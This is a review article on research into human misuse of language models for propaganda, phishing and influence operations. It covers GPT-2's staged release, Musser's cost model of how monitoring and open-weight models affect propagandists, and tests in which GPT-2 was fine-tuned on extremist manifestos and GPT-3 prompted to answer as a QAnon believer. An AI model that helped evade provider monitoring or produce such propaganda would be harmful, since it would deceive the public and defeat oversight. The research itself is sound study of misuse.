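# Research on the misuse of large language models before and after ChatGPT

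## Language models, their users and the idea of misuse before ChatGPT

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large amount of text and can then produce new text. Researchers who study misuse examine how people could use these models to deceive or harm others, for example by writing propaganda, scam emails or sham letters to officials, and to what extent people do so. The field took shape between 2018 and 2022, when few people could use a capable model. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model that takes requests in ordinary conversation, free of charge on the web. Researchers had previously had to rely mostly on reasoning about what ill-intentioned users might do, or acting it out themselves, but they could now compare those expectations with what users did.

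Most early studies concern OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and the instruction-following versions of GPT-3 that led to ChatGPT. These models share a basic design but differ in size and in what a person had to know and own to get useful text out of them. These requirements largely determine who can misuse a model.

### How a model produces text

A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary, which may be a word or a piece of one, a probability of coming next in a text. After "The cat sat on the", "mat" gets a high probability, "sofa" a lower one and "parliament" almost none. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure with the longer text, without checking whether any statement is true. A page of prose takes several hundred such draws.

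The probabilities come from training. A model contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them gradually so that the word that actually came next in existing text gets a higher probability. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word across eight million web pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which used much the same approach with 175 billion parameters.

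Language models choose words partly at random, so the same request yields different wording each time. This helps propagandists, because investigators often catch campaigns by their copied-and-pasted text, as *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) points out. But the randomness also makes the output erratic. OpenAI found that GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and that even on subjects common in its training data only about half the samples were reasonable. Brown and colleagues imagined a social media bot that writes sensible posts 99% of the time. Somebody would still have to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operator can scale it up. This is why much of the early work considered human-machine teams, in which a person writes the prompts (the text that goes into the model) and selects or edits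 the output.

### From training examples to plain requests

Suppose a teacher wants short explanations of famous events for six-year-olds, beginning with the Moon landing.

With GPT-2, the dependable way to get them was fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of texts so that it imitates them. The teacher would have had to gather many explanations written for small children, download the model's files, adapt some code and run the training on a computer with a suitable graphics processor. According to Brown and colleagues, fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In OpenAI's own demonstration, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon product reviews and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating and product category.

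GPT-3 made a less demanding method practical: few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern with no further training. Our teacher would type the names of several events, each followed by a suitable explanation, then "The Moon landing", and the model would write the explanation for it. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's input, and illustrated the idea with English phrases followed by their French translations. The method took some skill in composing the pattern but almost no programming, and an ordinary computer was enough because the model ran on OpenAI's machines.

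Without that skill, users could get odd results. The OpenAI researcher Jan Leike used the same example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might write about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how such a line would continue on a random web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth, so the teacher needs only to type the request.

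In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. They hired 40 contractors, who first had to invent instructions themselves because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from the models, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team adjusted the fine-tuned GPT-3 towards answers that the second model scored highly.

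The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and still did 71% of the time when the team gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt. The second figure is probably more relevant to misuse, because it suggests that a novice using InstructGPT could get better results than a practised user of GPT-3. However, the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the comparison covers ordinary tasks such as brainstorming and summarising, not writing propaganda.

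In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI presented InstructGPT as mostly easier to use than GPT-3 rather than more capable. It described the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out with prompts. OpenAI also warned that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, and that the remedy, teaching it to refuse some instructions reliably, remained an open problem.

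ChatGPT let users follow up on an answer with requests such as "make it shorter". To train it for conversation, people wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI also trained it to refuse inappropriate requests, but acknowledged that it would sometimes comply with harmful ones (OpenAI, 2022).

### Who could use the models

OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps, smaller versions first, because it feared misuse of the larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the version with 124 million parameters came out in February 2019, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download the files for each version, and a developer cannot monitor how people use such files or take them back once they are released. Most people could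 not have done much with the files directly, but a programmer named Adam King built a web page, TalkToTransformer.com, that let visitors try the published versions. OpenAI lists the page in its chronology of the release. Visitors did not need specialist skills to type an opening and read the model's continuation, but they could not fine-tune a model there.

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently, through an application programming interface (API). Users send text over the internet to a model on the provider's computers and get text back, and the provider can monitor the traffic and cut people off. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice: the income would pay for research, models this large were too expensive for most organisations to run, and the company could respond to misuse. OpenAI opened the API in June 2020 as a private beta for approved applicants only, and reviewed each proposed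 product before it went live.

Access widened fairly quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that in March 2021 GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day, with more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers using it, so people could already read its output in other companies' products. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in the countries it served. InstructGPT became the default model on the API two months later.

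In their survey of language models as of September 2022, Goldstein and colleagues list several that their developers kept entirely private, including Google's PaLM, and several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The largest open-weight model on the list, BLOOM, came from an international research project in July 2022 and matched GPT-3 in size. Goldstein and colleagues thought that fine-tuning the public models was probably beyond most individuals, but within the means of any state and many firms. A determined and well-funded group could therefore adapt and use a large language model without any company monitoring it, even before ChatGPT existed.

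| Date | Model | Who could use it | What a user needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, smallest version | Anyone, by download | Programming skill; a graphics processor for fine-tuning |
| November 2019 | GPT-2, full version | Anyone, by download | The same, with a stronger machine |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | Approved applicants, through the API | OpenAI's permission and well-chosen examples |
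| November 2021 | GPT-3 | Developers in supported countries, no waiting list | An account and well-chosen examples |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT as default | The same developers | An account and a plain instruction |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | Anyone, by download | Expertise and very powerful computers |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | The general public, free | A web browser and a plain request |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had written that an easy interface could make malicious use possible for people with no particular skill. ChatGPT was such an interface, but it ran on OpenAI's own computers, where the company could watch for abuse.

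### What counts as misuse

Misuse means the deliberate use of a model to deceive or harm others. Asking a model to invent court cases in order to fool a judge is misuse, whereas a student who unknowingly copies an invented case into an essay has made an error. Brown and colleagues make the same distinction in their paper on GPT-3, which discusses deliberate misuse separately from the biases a model picks up from its training text. Their list of possible misuses includes misinformation, spam, fraudulent student essays, phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software) and the abuse of legal and governmental processes. The usual example of such abuse is the mass of false comments about net neutrality sent to an American regulator in 2017. They argue that many of these activities require someone to write passable text, so the supply of writers limits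 them.

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change the opinions of a target audience, and Goldstein and colleagues stress that its content may be true or false. For example, a government employee who poses as a housewife in Ohio and posts accurate crime figures is taking part in an influence operation, even though the only falsehood is the poster's identity.

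Company rules do not always match researchers' definitions of misuse. In 2021, OpenAI banned deception and spam from its API, but also adult material and any content meant for political campaigning, even if it was honest. A company's count of violations may therefore include uses that researchers would not consider misuse.

### The Internet Research Agency

The influence operation that early researchers had most in mind was run by the Internet Research Agency and used no language model. The agency was an organisation in St Petersburg, owned by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose staff posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 US presidential election. The fullest official account is the US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose second volume (2019) covers social media. The committee found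 that the agency worked at the Kremlin's direction to help Donald Trump and damage Hillary Clinton, and that most of its material dealt more with divisive subjects such as race, immigration and gun rights than with the election itself. The agency targeted African Americans more than any other group, and one of its Facebook pages, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million engagements.

Paid advertisements were a small part of the agency's work, although early press coverage focused on them. The committee contrasted the roughly 3,400 advertisements the agency bought on Facebook and Instagram with its more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets, all passed off as the activity of ordinary users. The Facebook advertising cost about $100,000 over two years, while the agency's running costs were about $1.25 million a month. If spending held at that rate, the advertising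 accounted for roughly a third of one percent of it. The agency's activity on Instagram more than tripled after election day. These figures are incomplete, since the committee depended largely on the social media companies to identify the accounts.

It is easy to see why people who had just encountered GPT-2 thought of this. The organisation paid staff every month to write short texts in a foreign language, and they made mistakes typical of non-native writers. Goldstein and colleagues mention misused idioms, repeated grammatical errors and even a backtick in place of an apostrophe as clues that gave such accounts away. A model that writes fluent English and words each text differently would seem to reduce both the wage bill and the mistakes.

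It would have helped less with the agency's other work. The agency sent two employees to the United States in 2014 to gather intelligence, built up its false characters and their followings, and persuaded real Americans to sign petitions and help with rallies. In 2016 it brought about both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Influence operations rarely show a clearer effect, and this one depended on organising as well as writing. There is much weaker evidence that the agency's text changed opinions. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study by Christopher Bail and others, who compared Twitter users who had interacted with the agency's accounts in late 2017 with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The agency's work is still good evidence that a state will pay for deceptive text in bulk.

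Human operations of this general kind affected the first safeguards. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI says it capped the length of GPT-3's output because people in past influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. It does not say which operations it meant. By the Senate committee's counts, the Internet Research Agency's output was overwhelmingly tweets and posts, which a cap on length would hardly have hindered.

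Researchers have used six kinds of evidence to study whether language models could take over such work and, separately, whether anyone would use them for it. Forecasts rely on expert judgement about who might want the models and for what. In capability tests, researchers ask a model for harmful material and judge what it produces. Experiments on readers measure whether people can tell machine-written text from human writing, and whether the machine-written text changes their minds. In field trials, researchers send generated text to real institutions, or to people who do not know they are in a study. The companies that run the models publish threat reports describing misuse they found on their own services and stopped. Outside observers, including academics, journalists and security firms, search for machine-written text where it ends up.

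## Forecasts of misuse, 2018 to 2023

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published in February 2018, a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2, examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm people. The study grew out of a workshop at Oxford and covered drones, hacking and surveillance as well as text. It considered only technology that had at least been demonstrated or that seemed plausible within five years. That period ended in early 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT.

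### Arguing from the properties of AI

Brundage and colleagues had little misuse to observe, so they argued from general properties of AI systems. They called a system efficient if, after training, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times. They added that AI know-how spreads fast, since researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. If a system like this can do part of an attacker's work, more people can carry out the attack, each of them can attack more often, and it becomes worthwhile to attack people who were previously not worth the effort.

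Brundage and colleagues' main example was phishing. An ordinary phishing campaign sends one message to many people and makes money even though nearly all of them ignore it. Spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors the message to one person, works better, but somebody has to pick a valuable target, identify the target's friends and colleagues, and write a message that one of them might send. Attackers have therefore had to choose between sending a generic message to many people and tailored messages to a few. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to ease that choice. Stealing $50 from a victim is not worth a day of research, but it is worth a few cents of computing. Automation might also let attackers target people whose language they do not speak.

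*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) expected propaganda to become cheaper to tailor to its readers, and its greatest concern was the use of such propaganda by authoritarian states. The report also expected automation to make some people more willing to attack, because an attacker who never deals with the victim feels less empathy and has less fear of discovery.

This argument is useful for identifying which crimes are limited by labour costs. It is much less useful for predicting when those crimes will increase, because that depends on when a machine can do the task well enough, and in 2018 nobody could say when a machine would write a believable personal email. Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and that some might not be technically possible within five years. In one scenario, an AI system works out that a security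 manager likes model trains and picks a brochure as bait, but a hired freelancer still builds the malicious file. Brundage and colleagues also made general predictions that assume nobody develops adequate defences. These are hard to refute, because if a predicted attack does not appear, defences may have prevented it.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) proposed, among other measures, risk assessments before publication and access to risky systems through a central provider. Two of its contributors, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, soon had a chance to try similar measures at OpenAI.

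### OpenAI's decision about GPT-2

With GPT-2, OpenAI had to forecast the misuse of a particular model and act on that forecast. It warned of fake news articles, emails that impersonate someone, and automated abuse on social media. It responded by releasing four versions in stages between February and November 2019, a decision that drew wide press attention.

Solaiman and colleagues explain that OpenAI released the model in steps because larger versions wrote more coherently, so it expected the risk to rise with size. It hoped to learn from each version before releasing the next. The nine months also gave other people time to prepare. In May 2019 OpenAI published text samples from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, so that researchers could build detectors in advance. It also partnered with four research institutions to study misuse, detection, bias and readers'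 reactions.

OpenAI could delay access to a model like GPT-2 but could not prevent it. A student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently reproduced the model. The Munich student decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would not work once OpenAI had described the method, because motivated people could replicate it.

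They sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources:

- People with little skill and few resources, who may have an ideological motive or just be curious. The standard example is the internet users who in 2016 taught Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, Tay, to post offensive messages.
- People with moderate programming skill who can build a malicious product, such as a spam bot for forums or a generator of fake news articles.
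- "Advanced persistent threats", a term from computer security for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often with a state behind them.

Solaiman and colleagues thought state-backed groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but OpenAI was least able to see what these groups were doing. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but little sign of anyone attempting it. That finding is reassuring only about amateurs and small-time programmers. The company also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, though it did not say which governments or for what purpose.

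The most specific prediction came from Solaiman and colleagues, who in late 2019 expected someone to offer a public service that made it easy to produce synthetic text at scale. It was still hard to get convincing messages from GPT-2 without a person checking them, and they thought this difficulty would tempt someone to build such a service. They compared it to the DeepFakes app, which let ordinary users put one person's face on another's body in a video, and to LOIC, a program that lets unskilled users help flood a website with traffic. They called such a service a substantial threat but did not estimate when it would appear. OpenAI opened its own, monitored API seven months after the prediction.

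### Actors, behaviour and content

The most detailed forecast came from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In October 2021 they held a workshop with 30 specialists in AI, influence operations and policy. Goldstein and colleagues developed the workshop's ideas into a study published in January 2023. They grouped their predictions under three headings borrowed from the researcher Camille François: the actors behind an operation, their behavior, and the content they spread.

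They reasoned that cheaper writing would attract more groups to propaganda, including poorer and less talented ones. They also expected firms that sell propaganda to win more business. Politicians were already hiring companies that looked like ordinary marketing agencies, and an agency that automated its writing could undercut its rivals. Because such an agency also has honest clients, an AI company reviewing its application would probably approve it.

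The simplest change in behaviour would be for propagandists to produce more of the same kind of content, with a model replacing or assisting the writers. Propagandists often try out a message on one platform before spreading it to others, and with a model they could try many more versions. Goldstein and colleagues also described tactics that are impractical with human labour, such as writing a separate version of an article for every combination of readers' age, sex, region and other traits, or using a chatbot to argue with one target at a time. They took the chatbot tactic seriously partly because an earlier experiment had found that talking to a chatbot could change people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine.

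In their predictions about content, they say a language model could help propagandists avoid clues that give operations away, such as misused slang and copied text. Longer articles carry other risks of exposure. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, ran a news site called Inside Syria Media Center under the names of invented journalists. These personas began to plagiarise one another, and the site was exposed after an editor who had received a submission noticed. People linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for, but some became suspicious and investigated their employer. A language model can write original articles, so propagandists would not need to plagiarise or hire writers who might expose them.

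### What the forecasters did not know

Goldstein and colleagues had "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations, but called the form this would take unclear. They listed five unknowns:

- which abilities useful for persuasion would emerge from ordinary research;
- whether a model built for propaganda would work better than a general one;
- how much various actors would invest in language models;
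- whether governments or industries would develop norms against such use;
- when easy-to-use tools for generating text would become public.

In their overview of the technology in 2022, Goldstein and colleagues wrote that no free online tool could generate state-of-the-art text at scale. As an example of how this might change, they described a leading model online with an easy interface, free for anyone to use. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which closely fits that description, before the study came out.

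Artificial profile pictures were a precedent for expecting easier access to matter. Propagandists once had to run an image model on their own machines to make a photograph of a person who did not exist. Then websites began to offer such faces at a click, and the pictures became common in influence operations. Goldstein and colleagues thought it quite possible that propagandists would have used few or none of these pictures without the sites. If language models follow the same pattern, propagandists with no knowledge of machine learning should have started using them soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

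They also thought that some propagandists would gain little by paying for a better model. Many operations rely on large numbers of short posts aimed at people who give them little attention, and the models of 2022 could more or less write those already.

### Four places to stop an operation

The second half of the study is about prevention. For a propagandist to use a language model effectively, a capable model must exist, the propagandist must have access to it, the text must reach an audience, and it must affect that audience. Goldstein and colleagues treated each requirement as a stage where somebody could intervene.

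At the construction stage, developers could try to build models whose output carries a hidden statistical trace. At the access stage, they could restrict who uses a model and for what. At the distribution stage, social media platforms could require proof that a person is behind each account, and public bodies that invite comments could make it harder to flood them with submissions. At the last stage, schools and other institutions could teach people to judge what they read.

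Goldstein and colleagues assessed whether each measure was technically possible, whether the necessary people would cooperate, what damage it might do and how much it would help. Few measures do well on all four criteria. Identifying and removing all machine-written text on the internet would solve the problem, but nobody can do it, while warning people about such text is easy but achieves little. Some measures could backfire. A model that sticks to the facts might serve a propagandist better than one that invents them, since successful influence operations usually build on something true. If only one developer adopts a safeguard, propagandists may just switch to another developer's model. Goldstein and colleagues did not endorse any particular measure.

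### What a post costs

All these forecasts assume that language models make propaganda cheaper. In 2020 participants at another workshop had disagreed about exactly this, some of them suspecting that people would remain the cheaper option. Goldstein and colleagues answered with a short calculation. If one in five of a model's outputs is usable, a reviewer has to read five on average to find a good one, so a human-machine team saves money as long as reading five posts takes less time than writing one. One of the co-authors, Micah Musser of CSET, then built a fuller model. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used these quantities:

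- w, the hourly wage
- L, the number of posts a person can write in an hour
- α, how many times faster a person can prompt for and review an output than write a post
- IC, the cost of running the language model once
- p, the share of outputs that are usable, if necessary after light editing

A handwritten post costs w/L. Checking one output costs w/(αL) in wages plus IC for the computing, and the reviewer has to check 1/p outputs on average to find a usable one. The team is therefore cheaper whenever

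(w/(αL) + IC) × 1/p < w/L.

Computing costs so little compared with wages that this comes close to α > 1/p, which is the rule in the shorter calculation.

Musser took wages and output from job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, a later Russian operation that appeared to have links to the agency. In these sources, wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. For α, Musser used a range of 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers reviewing machine-suggested code.

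The midpoints of the ranges are a wage of $5.47 an hour, 15 handwritten posts an hour, an α of 6 and a computing cost of about one cent per output. At these values, a handwritten post costs about 36 cents. A reviewer checks 90 outputs an hour, so each output costs about 6 cents in wages, or 7 cents with computing. Each usable post then costs a little over 9 cents if three quarters of the outputs are usable, and 28 cents if only a quarter are. Writing by hand is cheaper only if fewer than about 19% of the outputs are usable.

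Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. On average, the language model broke even when 25% of its outputs were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. The average is higher than in the worked example because a slow reviewer raises the break-even point by more than a fast one lowers it. If 75% of outputs were usable, Musser estimated that the model would save an average of $3 million on ten million tweets, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

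The conclusion that a team can save money by using a language model looks fairly safe, since it holds even under very pessimistic assumptions about the model. The size of the saving is much less certain, because the wage figures come from a handful of Russian sources and reviewing computer code may be very different from reviewing propaganda. Musser also left out improvements in quality, such as fewer language mistakes and less copied text, so a propagandist might benefit even if the model saved no money.

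### How monitoring changes the sum

To include a provider's monitoring in the calculation, Musser supposed that each output carries some probability λ of giving the user away, and that each detection costs the user a penalty P, chiefly the time needed to open a new account. Rejected outputs can give the user away too, so the expected cost of a usable post becomes

(w/(αL) + IC + λP) × 1/p.

Musser put the penalty at between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. The costs below use the other values from the worked example and assume that three quarters of outputs are usable.

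| Chance of detection per output | Average reviewing time between detections | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | 9 cents |
| 0.1% | 11 hours | 10 cents |
| 1% | 67 minutes | 19 cents |
| 3% | 22 minutes | 37 cents |
| 10% | 7 minutes | $1.01 |

Since writing by hand costs 36 cents, monitoring eliminates the saving at a detection rate of about 3%. Musser's average across the random combinations was 4%, with an interval from 0.9% to 12%. A provider would have to interrupt the propagandist several times a day to reach such a rate. In a companion article, CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists?*, Musser conceded that a 10% rate would be extremely hard to reach. An easier method is to make new accounts more laborious to open. Only the product of λ and P matters in the formula, so doubling that labor deters a propagandist as much as doubling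 the detection rate.

The result changes when the propagandist can download an open-weight model, which nobody monitors. If 75% of the monitored model's outputs are usable and 70% of the open-weight model's are, using the open-weight model adds only about half a cent per output, excluding setup costs. A detection rate of 0.07% is then enough to make the propagandist switch, so monitoring adds almost nothing to the propagandist's costs. Musser calculated that if the open-weight model performs 90% as well and more than half of each model's outputs are usable, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million tweets. In its summary of the Goldstein study, CSET had already predicted, without calculating costs, that propagandists would probably move to open models if companies restricted the best ones.

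Musser also asked when a propagandist should pay for a custom model. Fine-tuning an open-weight model for $600 would be worth it after roughly 130,000 outputs, if the alternative was an equally good monitored model with a detection rate of 0.1%. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million, the estimated cost of GPT-3, would be worth it over fine-tuning only after about 410 million outputs. By comparison, only three countries had more than ten million tweets in the operations that Twitter disclosed between 2018 and 2021. An earlier study had estimated that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million social media comments a year, but many separate officials write them, and none would gain by paying to train a model. Musser therefore thought it unlikely that a state would train a large model just for propaganda.

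Propagandists may not calculate these costs. Musser pointed out that a department whose standing depends on its headcount would not want to replace its writers, and that Russia made little use of fake video for years after the technology existed. Artificial images became more common in disinformation only when easy-to-use image generators appeared. Musser took this as a sign that ease of use influences propagandists more than capability does. If so, many would choose a monitored chat service over a cheaper model that they had to install themselves.

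### Is writing the bottleneck?

Saving money on writing matters only if writing is a large part of an operation's costs, and Musser acknowledged that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more. Musser's $3 million would have covered less than three months of running costs at the Internet Research Agency, which posted about ten million tweets.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) went further in *Misinformation reloaded?*, arguing that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already cheap to produce and easy to find, yet the average internet user consumes very few of them. A small group of strongly partisan or distrustful people consumes most of them, and nothing suggests that this group lacks false stories to read. Additional stories would also have to compete for a fixed amount of human attention. On this view, demand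 limits the spread of misinformation, so increasing the supply would change little.

They answered the claim that AI would make misinformation more convincing by arguing that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved falsehoods. They added that journalists can use the same tools, and that reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. As for personalisation, they argued that a language model does not make it cheaper to show a message to a particular person, and that studies of political messages tailored to their recipients have mostly found small effects.

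Goldstein and colleagues had raised some of these doubts themselves. They wrote that an operation's success depends on its content reaching the target, and that people tend to resist messages that contradict their beliefs. They also warned that the effects of propaganda are very hard to measure, and that intelligence services have exaggerated their successes to impress their superiors.

After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet* that the large effects others had predicted had not appeared. They cited an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. These studies are strong evidence about open campaigning when voters already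 know the candidates, but weaker evidence about covert messages on unfamiliar subjects. Goldstein and colleagues mention the 1980s Soviet campaign that blamed the American government for creating HIV. A 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans believed the virus came from a government laboratory, but the campaign ran for years, and its effect is difficult to separate from other reasons for distrust.

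The two sides disagree partly because they wrote about different subjects. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote about misinformation and its readers. Influence operations can use true statements, and some aim only to distract people, which mediocre text in bulk may be enough to do. A phishing email needs only one person to open it, and false comments sent to a regulator need no willing readers, so the argument about demand hardly applies to these uses. Simon, Altay and Mercier themselves mentioned scams and identity theft as problems that the worry about misinformation might overshadow.

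Better writing could also make distribution a little easier. If platforms find fake accounts by their copied text, accounts that never repeat themselves may last longer and reach more people, although platforms can look for other clues. The evidence on quality is mixed. In the survey experiment *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*, GPT-3's articles could persuade Americans about as well as real foreign propaganda when a person edited the prompt or selected the best output. This supports Musser's assumption that a model can replace a writer, but it does not show that the model can persuade people the writer could not.

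The objection is weakest when applied to conversation. Simon, Altay and Mercier considered whether chatbots might befriend people in large numbers and then mislead them, but set the idea aside as entirely speculative. Goldstein and colleagues had singled out chat as a potentially important means of influence. The sceptics rely on competition for attention, and a chatbot that holds someone's attention for an hour avoids much of that competition, though it still needs someone willing to talk to it.

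Musser predicted that propagandists could save money by using language models to write posts and articles, while Simon, Altay and Mercier predicted that the public would barely notice. Both predictions would be right if the models made this material cheaper to produce but few people read it.

### The forecasts in testable form

Most of these forecasts include no date or number. Goldstein and colleagues expressed high confidence in only one judgement, that language models would be useful for influence operations, and it is so broad that a single propagandist who found them useful would confirm it. The table therefore restates the main forecasts as claims that evidence of actual use could contradict.

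| Forecast | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More attackers send personalised phishing messages, including in languages they do not speak | Brundage and colleagues | Personalised phishing remains the work of a few skilled groups |
| Unskilled people begin to misuse language models once an easy interface exists | Solaiman and colleagues | Known cases after November 2022 still come almost entirely from skilled groups |
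| New and poorer groups start influence operations, and hired firms do more of the work | Goldstein and colleagues | The same states and organisations as before account for nearly all cases |
| Propagandists adopt new tactics such as one-to-one persuasion by chatbot | Goldstein and colleagues | They use models only to write and translate the usual posts and articles |
| Operations become harder to discover because their text no longer repeats | Goldstein and colleagues | Investigators find operations that use models as readily as those that do not |
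| Propagandists leave monitored services for open-weight models | Musser | They keep opening new accounts with the companies that ban them |
| States do not train large models solely for propaganda | Musser | A state proves to have done so |
| A larger supply of false content does not bring it a much larger audience | Simon, Altay and Mercier | Operations that use models reach far more real people than similar earlier ones |

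## Tests of what the models could write

Musser's calculation leaves open what share of a model's outputs a propagandist could use. Researchers can estimate that share by asking a model for propaganda and reading what it writes. Two American research centres did this with GPT-2 and GPT-3 between 2019 and 2021, using access that OpenAI gave them. Once developers began training models to refuse harmful requests, researchers also started to count how often the models refused.

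### Training GPT-2 on extremist writing

OpenAI had four partners during the staged release of GPT-2, including the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California. Three of the center's researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, thought that extremists might have little interest in fake news as such. Extremists often try to swamp the discussion under a popular video or forum post, which requires a lot of text that roughly fits the topic and keeps to the ideology. The researchers tested whether GPT-2 could write such text, and Solaiman and colleagues published the study as an appendix to their report in November 2019.

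The Middlebury team collected four sets of texts. The white supremacist set contained manifestos by five men who had committed or attempted mass killings, and the jihadist set contained translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The anarchist set contained a book and 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine. The Marxist-Leninist set relied on older works, including some by Lenin and Mao, because recent writing by groups outside government was scarce.

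The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) later reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that training the model on shooters' manifestos took 10 to 12 hours. They had rented a machine of modest power to match what a group without state backing could afford.

Each model then wrote about 50 texts from the same opening phrase. To see whether a model would keep to its theme, the researchers used the last sentence of each output as the next prompt three times, then joined the four pieces.

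The team considered ideology hard to score directly, so it measured vocabulary instead and used no human raters. One measure picked out words that were frequent in one model's output and rare in the others'. For the fine-tuned models, these words fitted the ideology, while those of the ordinary GPT-2 came from many different topics. The team also had programs sort the texts into four groups by wording. The groups matched the ideologies quite well, though one program produced no group that was recognisably right-wing extremist.

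A text can use all the right words and still make no sense, so matching vocabulary is a weak test. The samples printed in the study are very uneven. The jihadist one soon turns into nonsense, while the anarchist one could pass for a newspaper column on income inequality. In another text, the right-wing model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to Islam. The researchers traced this to one of the manifestos, which sets out arguments against Christianity to rebut them.

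They also ran a small number of texts through Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI. Grover missed most of the fine-tuned models' output but almost never flagged human writing. The team suggested that investigators could therefore check a whole network of accounts and suspect it if the detector flagged even one or two percent of its posts. This only works if the detector wrongly flags well under one percent of human posts, and the team's sample was too small to establish that.

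### What changed with GPT-3

The fine-tuned models were inflexible. The one trained on shooters' manifestos wrote everything in the tone of a manifesto, and nobody could easily convert a white supremacist model into a jihadist one. An extremist group that wanted forum chatter as well as manifestos would have had to collect new texts and train again.

In 2020 McGuffie and Newhouse repeated the exercise with GPT-3, which they accessed through OpenAI's academic programme. This time they used few-shot prompting instead of training, giving the model a few posts, paragraphs or forum messages as examples.

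McGuffie and Newhouse's most instructive test concerned QAnon, an American conspiracy theory that Donald Trump was fighting a secret satanic elite. When they asked GPT-3 about QAnon, it gave neutral and largely accurate answers, including that there was no evidence for the movement's claims about its founder. They then put just three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view before the same questions, and GPT-3 answered as a believer would. It had evidently learned a good deal about the theory from its training text.

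GPT-3 also continued threads in the style of a defunct neo-Nazi forum, writing as several users who said different things, and it could start new threads on its own. It wrote antisemitic comments in Russian from English instructions, but made more grammatical mistakes than it did in English. It also wrote manifestos, which were the only kind of text the 2019 models had been trained to produce.

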